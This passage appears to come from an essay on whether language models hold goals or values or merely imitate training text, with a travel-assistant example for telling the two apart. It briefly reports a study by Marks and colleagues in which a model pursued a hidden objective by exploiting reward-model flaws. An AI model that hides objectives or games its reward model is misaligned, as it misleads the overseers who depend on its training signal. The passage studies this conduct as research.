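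*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) concludes that language models have an intrinsic system of values that researchers can measure, but it attributes how models express those values to three factors, including the environment. A value that changes predictably with the environment could still help forecast behaviour, but "this model wants X" would then be shorthand for a statement about when the model wants X.

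The useless key supports the sceptics' view, because anyone who had read a lot about games would expect a character in a maze to pick up a key, while the stated goal gave the model no reason to do so. The sceptics have more trouble explaining the hidden objective in the study by Marks and colleagues, because the model exploited flaws that it had never practised exploiting. They could reply that the model had read about those flaws, and that its answers resembled the kind that, according to the documents, reward models score highly.

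As this reply shows, a sceptic who chooses the relevant text afterwards can explain every result by similarity, because almost any answer resembles something in a training set of that size. Somebody who chooses the goal afterwards can also explain every result, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed for people. A fair comparison would require both sides to state their predictions before the test. Goals have usually been compared with a much weaker alternative than this. MEG uses random choice as its baseline, and Everitt and colleagues use random behaviour.

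If the travel assistant learned from the bookings of thrifty people, both explanations, that it copies them and that it wants to save customers money, will usually predict the same fare. To tell the explanations apart, the firm needs a case in which thrifty people tend to fail to save money. For example, they might often book the lowest fare and overlook a baggage charge that makes it the most expensive option. An assistant that copied them would book that fare too, but one that wanted to save customers money and had read about the charge would choose another.
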